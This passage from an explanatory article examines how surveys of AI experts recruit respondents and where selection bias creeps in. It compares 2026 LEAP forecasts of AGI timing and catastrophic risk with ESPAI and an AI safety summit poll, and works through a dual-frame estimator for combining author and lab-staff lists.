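Referral could reach an engineer who appears on no public list. LEAP's rules made this less likely, because anyone a participant recommended had to qualify through another recruitment route or have at least 1,000 academic citations (300 for students and postgraduate researchers). These rules exclude people with no evident expertise, but they also mean that anyone not credited on a model must again qualify through publications.

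Well-connected people are also more likely to be named. Someone known to 30 participants may be ten times as likely to be invited as someone known to three. A surveyor can ask people how many others in the field they know and give less weight to those with many contacts, but the answers will be guesses, and weighting can't correct for the absence of people whom nobody names.

LEAP's respondents were also more likely than the people first invited to have ties to effective altruism, a movement in which concern about AI risk is common (about 28% compared with 14%). The team defined these ties broadly, counting anyone whose work focuses on AI safety. Giving this group less weight did not meaningfully change the results of the first three surveys, though most of those questions were about AI's progress and use rather than catastrophe.

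### What the panel forecast in 2026

In April and May 2026, LEAP asked about AGI. It defined AGI as a commercially available system that can outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in each mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of a person. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that the median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system exists. Assuming this happens, the median date was 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters.

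These dates assume that AGI arrives this century, which matters when comparing them with other forecasts. If AGI has an 80% chance of arriving this century, and a 50% chance of arriving by 2050 given that it does, then its overall chance of arriving by 2050 is 40%. The overall chance reaches 50% when the conditional chance reaches 62.5% (0.5 / 0.8). The experts' conditional forecast rises from 50% in 2050 to 75% in 2065, so this would happen around 2057. The calculation is approximate because it combines the medians of separate answers.

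The superforecasters' date of 2047 matches ESPAI's date for HLMI, but this is a coincidence. HLMI includes physical tasks, which should make it harder to achieve than LEAP's AGI. But ESPAI asked only whether the technology would be feasible, while LEAP requires a product on the market and a panel majority that recognizes it as AGI.

An earlier LEAP figure, 23% for "rapid progress" by 2030, also depends on what panelists will say. The institute clarified in November 2025 that this is the share of the panel that the average expert expected to choose that scenario. It isn't the probability of rapid progress. An expert would answer 25% whether they were certain that a quarter of the panel would choose the scenario or only thought a quarter was the best guess.

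LEAP's latest estimates of catastrophic risk, from May and June 2026, cover an AI-related catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of the world's population within five years. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) gives the experts' median estimates for two scenarios.

| Catastrophe by | If AI progress to 2030 is slow | If AI progress to 2030 is rapid |
|---|---|---|
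| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

If moderate progress carries a risk between the two, the overall risk by 2100 is between 2% and 10%, depending on how likely each scenario is. ESPAI's median of 5% for the next 100 years falls inside that range, but it is for a different event. LEAP's event includes disasters that most of humanity survives and excludes a permanent loss of control in which few people die.

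The panel thought a smaller disaster was much more likely. The median expert gave a 62% chance that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage by 2050. Superforecasters gave 70%, and members of the public gave 35%.

Differences between the four expert groups have been small. In the first three surveys, 32 of 408 comparisons between pairs of groups were statistically significant, when chance alone would produce about 20. But these comparisons could hide a difference between frontier lab staff and other experts, because only about a quarter of the industry group worked for the five leading companies. If their answers averaged 20 points higher than those of other industry staff, they would raise the group's average by only about five points. Karger and colleagues also found more disagreement within groups than between them, but they combined industry staff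 with policy researchers in most of their analysis.

### A poll of AI safety leaders

A February 2026 poll shows how strongly the choice of participants can affect the results. The organizers of the Summit on Existential Security, an invitation-only meeting for leaders in reducing extinction risks, asked attendees for their forecasts before the event. Among the 59 who agreed to share their answers, the median probability of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 was 25%, and the median date for a 50% chance of AGI was 2033.

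| | ESPAI, 2023 | LEAP experts, 2026 | Summit attendees, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk estimate | 5% | 2% to 10%, depending on AI progress | 25% |
| Event | AI causes extinction or disempowerment within 100 years | AI-related catastrophe kills over 10% of people by 2100 | Extinction or disempowerment from any cause before 2100 |
| Date for a 50% chance | 2047 | 2050, if it happens this century | 2033 |
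| Milestone | Machines do every task better and more cheaply | AI beats top professionals in non-physical work | AI can fully automate over 90% of jobs |

Some of the difference in the risk estimates arises because the summit attendees were estimating risk from all causes, not just AI. That can't explain the difference in AGI dates. The summit's definition of AGI included physical jobs, which several attendees said made their dates later, but the attendees' median date was still 17 years earlier than that of LEAP's experts.

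Selection is the more likely explanation. People who think advanced AI is distant or harmless seldom make a career of preventing extinction, and the organizers would be unlikely to invite those who do. A critic also objected that the organizers had invited people partly for their shared outlook and given them influential memos to read. One organizer replied that many attendees had probably answered before reading the memos.

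If the lab staff missing from ESPAI make up 5% of researchers, adding them would move its 2047 date by about two and a half years at most. Surveying summit attendees instead of published authors gives a date 14 years earlier. Recruiting lab staff through AI safety networks might therefore replace a small coverage error with a larger selection error, because the lab employees best connected to those networks are the ones who work on safety.

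### Surveys inside the labs

The labs have the best sampling frame, because they know who works for them. Anthropic's staff survey got far more responses from lab employees than any outside survey has reported. But the company chose the questions and decided what to publish, and employees may doubt that an internal poll is anonymous. If OpenAI and Google DeepMind ran their own polls with different questions, nobody could combine the answers.

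An outside team could avoid some of these problems by writing the questions and keeping the answers, while each lab sends the invitation to all its research staff. The lab would tell the team how many people it had invited, but not their names. Single-use links would stop anyone from answering twice. The team could then calculate a response rate for each lab, although it would have to trust the lab to have invited everyone.

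### Combining an author list with a staff list

If a surveyor uses such a staff list as well as the usual author list, adding the two sets of answers together would count people on both lists twice. Survey statisticians call this a dual-frame problem. According to Lohr's *Multiple-frame surveys for a multiple-data-source world* (2021), Hartley first solved it rigorously in 1962.

The method divides people into three groups: those only on the author list (*a*), those only on the staff list (*b*), and those on both (*ab*). The surveyor takes a separate random sample from each list. If T is the sum of everyone's answers in the whole population, Hartley's estimate of it is:

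T = T<sub>a</sub> + θ × T<sub>ab</sub>(authors) + (1 − θ) × T<sub>ab</sub>(staff) + T<sub>b</sub>

The two middle terms both estimate the total for people on both lists, one from the author sample and the other from the staff sample. The number θ, between 0 and 1, sets how much weight each estimate gets. Because θ and 1 − θ add up to 1, the formula counts people on both lists only once. Dividing T by the number of people gives the average.

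The earlier invented example had 21,800 authors and 2,000 lab researchers, with 500 people on both lists. Suppose the surveyor samples every tenth author and every fifth lab researcher, asks for the probability of HLMI by 2047, and gets an answer from everyone sampled. The answers are also invented.

| Group | People | Answers from author sample | Answers from staff sample | Average probability |
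|---|---|---|---|---|
| Author list only | 21,300 | 2,130 | None | 50% |
| Both lists | 500 | 50 | 100 | 66% (author sample), 60% (staff sample) |
| Staff list only | 1,500 | None | 300 | 70% |

The author sample supplied a third of the answers from people on both lists, so a reasonable choice for θ is 1/3. The estimated total is then:

T = 21,300 × 0.50 + 1/3 × 500 × 0.66 + 2/3 × 500 × 0.60 + 1,500 × 0.70 = 12,010

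Dividing by 23,300 people gives an average of 51.5%. An unweighted average of all 2,580 answers would be 53.0%, because the surveyor sampled lab staff more heavily than authors. The design also gives a separate estimate for lab staff of (110 + 200 + 1,050) / 2,000, or 68%. The author sample alone would have included 50 lab researchers, all of them published.

*Calibration estimation in dual frame surveys* (2013) explains that the estimate is right on average for any fixed θ. Hartley chose the value that makes the estimate least variable. If θ is 1, the estimate uses only the author sample for people on both lists. The surveyor could then remove known authors from the staff list before sending invitations, which statisticians call a screening design. This avoids inviting anyone twice but requires matching the lists first.

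Lohr (2021) lists the assumptions behind such estimates in a set of slides, and an AI survey would break several of them. One is that the two lists together cover the whole population, but they would miss unpublished researchers at other companies. Another is that everyone sampled responds, but only about 15% did in ESPAI. If 40 of the 400 lab staff sampled in the example responded, each would have to represent 50 people instead of five, and the surveyor would have to assume that those 40 resembled the 360 who did not respond.

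The surveyor also has to know which lists each respondent is on. *A method to correct for frame membership error in dual frame estimators* addresses errors in this information. If the surveyor wrongly classed 30 of the 300 unpublished lab staff as authors, θ would reduce their weight by a third, so their answers would represent 100 people instead of 150. Asking respondents whether they had a paper at one of the six venues in the relevant year would catch most such errors.

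### Why lab staff may still not answer

A complete list of lab staff would not remove their reasons for staying silent. Confidentiality can lead people to skip single questions as well as whole surveys. Several LEAP panelists skip questions because they have inside information. This is honest of them, especially as the panel pays prizes for accuracy, but it removes the best-informed answers from the questions where inside access matters most. They could more easily answer questions about the distant future or the whole industry than questions about next year's benchmark scores.

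Some staff may also need their employer's permission to take part in outside research or accept payment for it. Labs could help, with little effort, by stating publicly that employees may answer certain academic surveys. Without such a statement, cautious employees won't take part, and their opinions may well differ from those of employees willing to take the risk.

Anonymity is harder to protect in small groups. LEAP had 20 respondents from five companies, an average of four per company, so a breakdown by employer and job could identify people. Averages can also reveal one person's answer. If a survey reports that 12 lab respondents gave an average of 60%, and that the 11 who are not executives gave an average of 57%, the executive's answer must have been 93% (12 × 60 − 11 × 57 = 93). Surveyors can prevent this by combining the labs' results and by not publishing overlapping breakdowns of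 small groups.

Money is a weak incentive for people with high salaries. ESPAI's $50 for about 16 minutes comes to nearly $190 an hour. LEAP pays experts $166.67 a survey, or about $230 an hour at the median completion time of 44 minutes. Someone who earns $400,000 to $500,000 a year makes a similar amount per hour, so the problem may be that the total is too small. A shorter survey or an invitation from a respected colleague might work better. Surveyors could test both on random groups, as AI Impacts did with payment.

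### What a survey could report now

Author surveys could provide much more information about lab staff without a new sampling frame. Survey teams could add a question on whether respondents work at a frontier lab, used to work at one, or never have, and list the companies so that everyone uses the same definition. They could then report the number of lab respondents for each question and, if the group is large enough to protect individual answers, the main results with and without those respondents.

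With 24 lab answers, as in the invented ESPAI example, a reported share of 50% would have a margin of error of about 20 points even if the respondents were a random sample. That is too wide to detect a modest disagreement with academics, but it could reveal a very large one. Surveyors who repeat the same questions could also combine lab answers from several rounds if they report the date of each round and count each person once. If a round has fewer than ten lab answers, surveyors can publish only the number of answers, so that readers know not to treat the survey's headline date as the labs' view.
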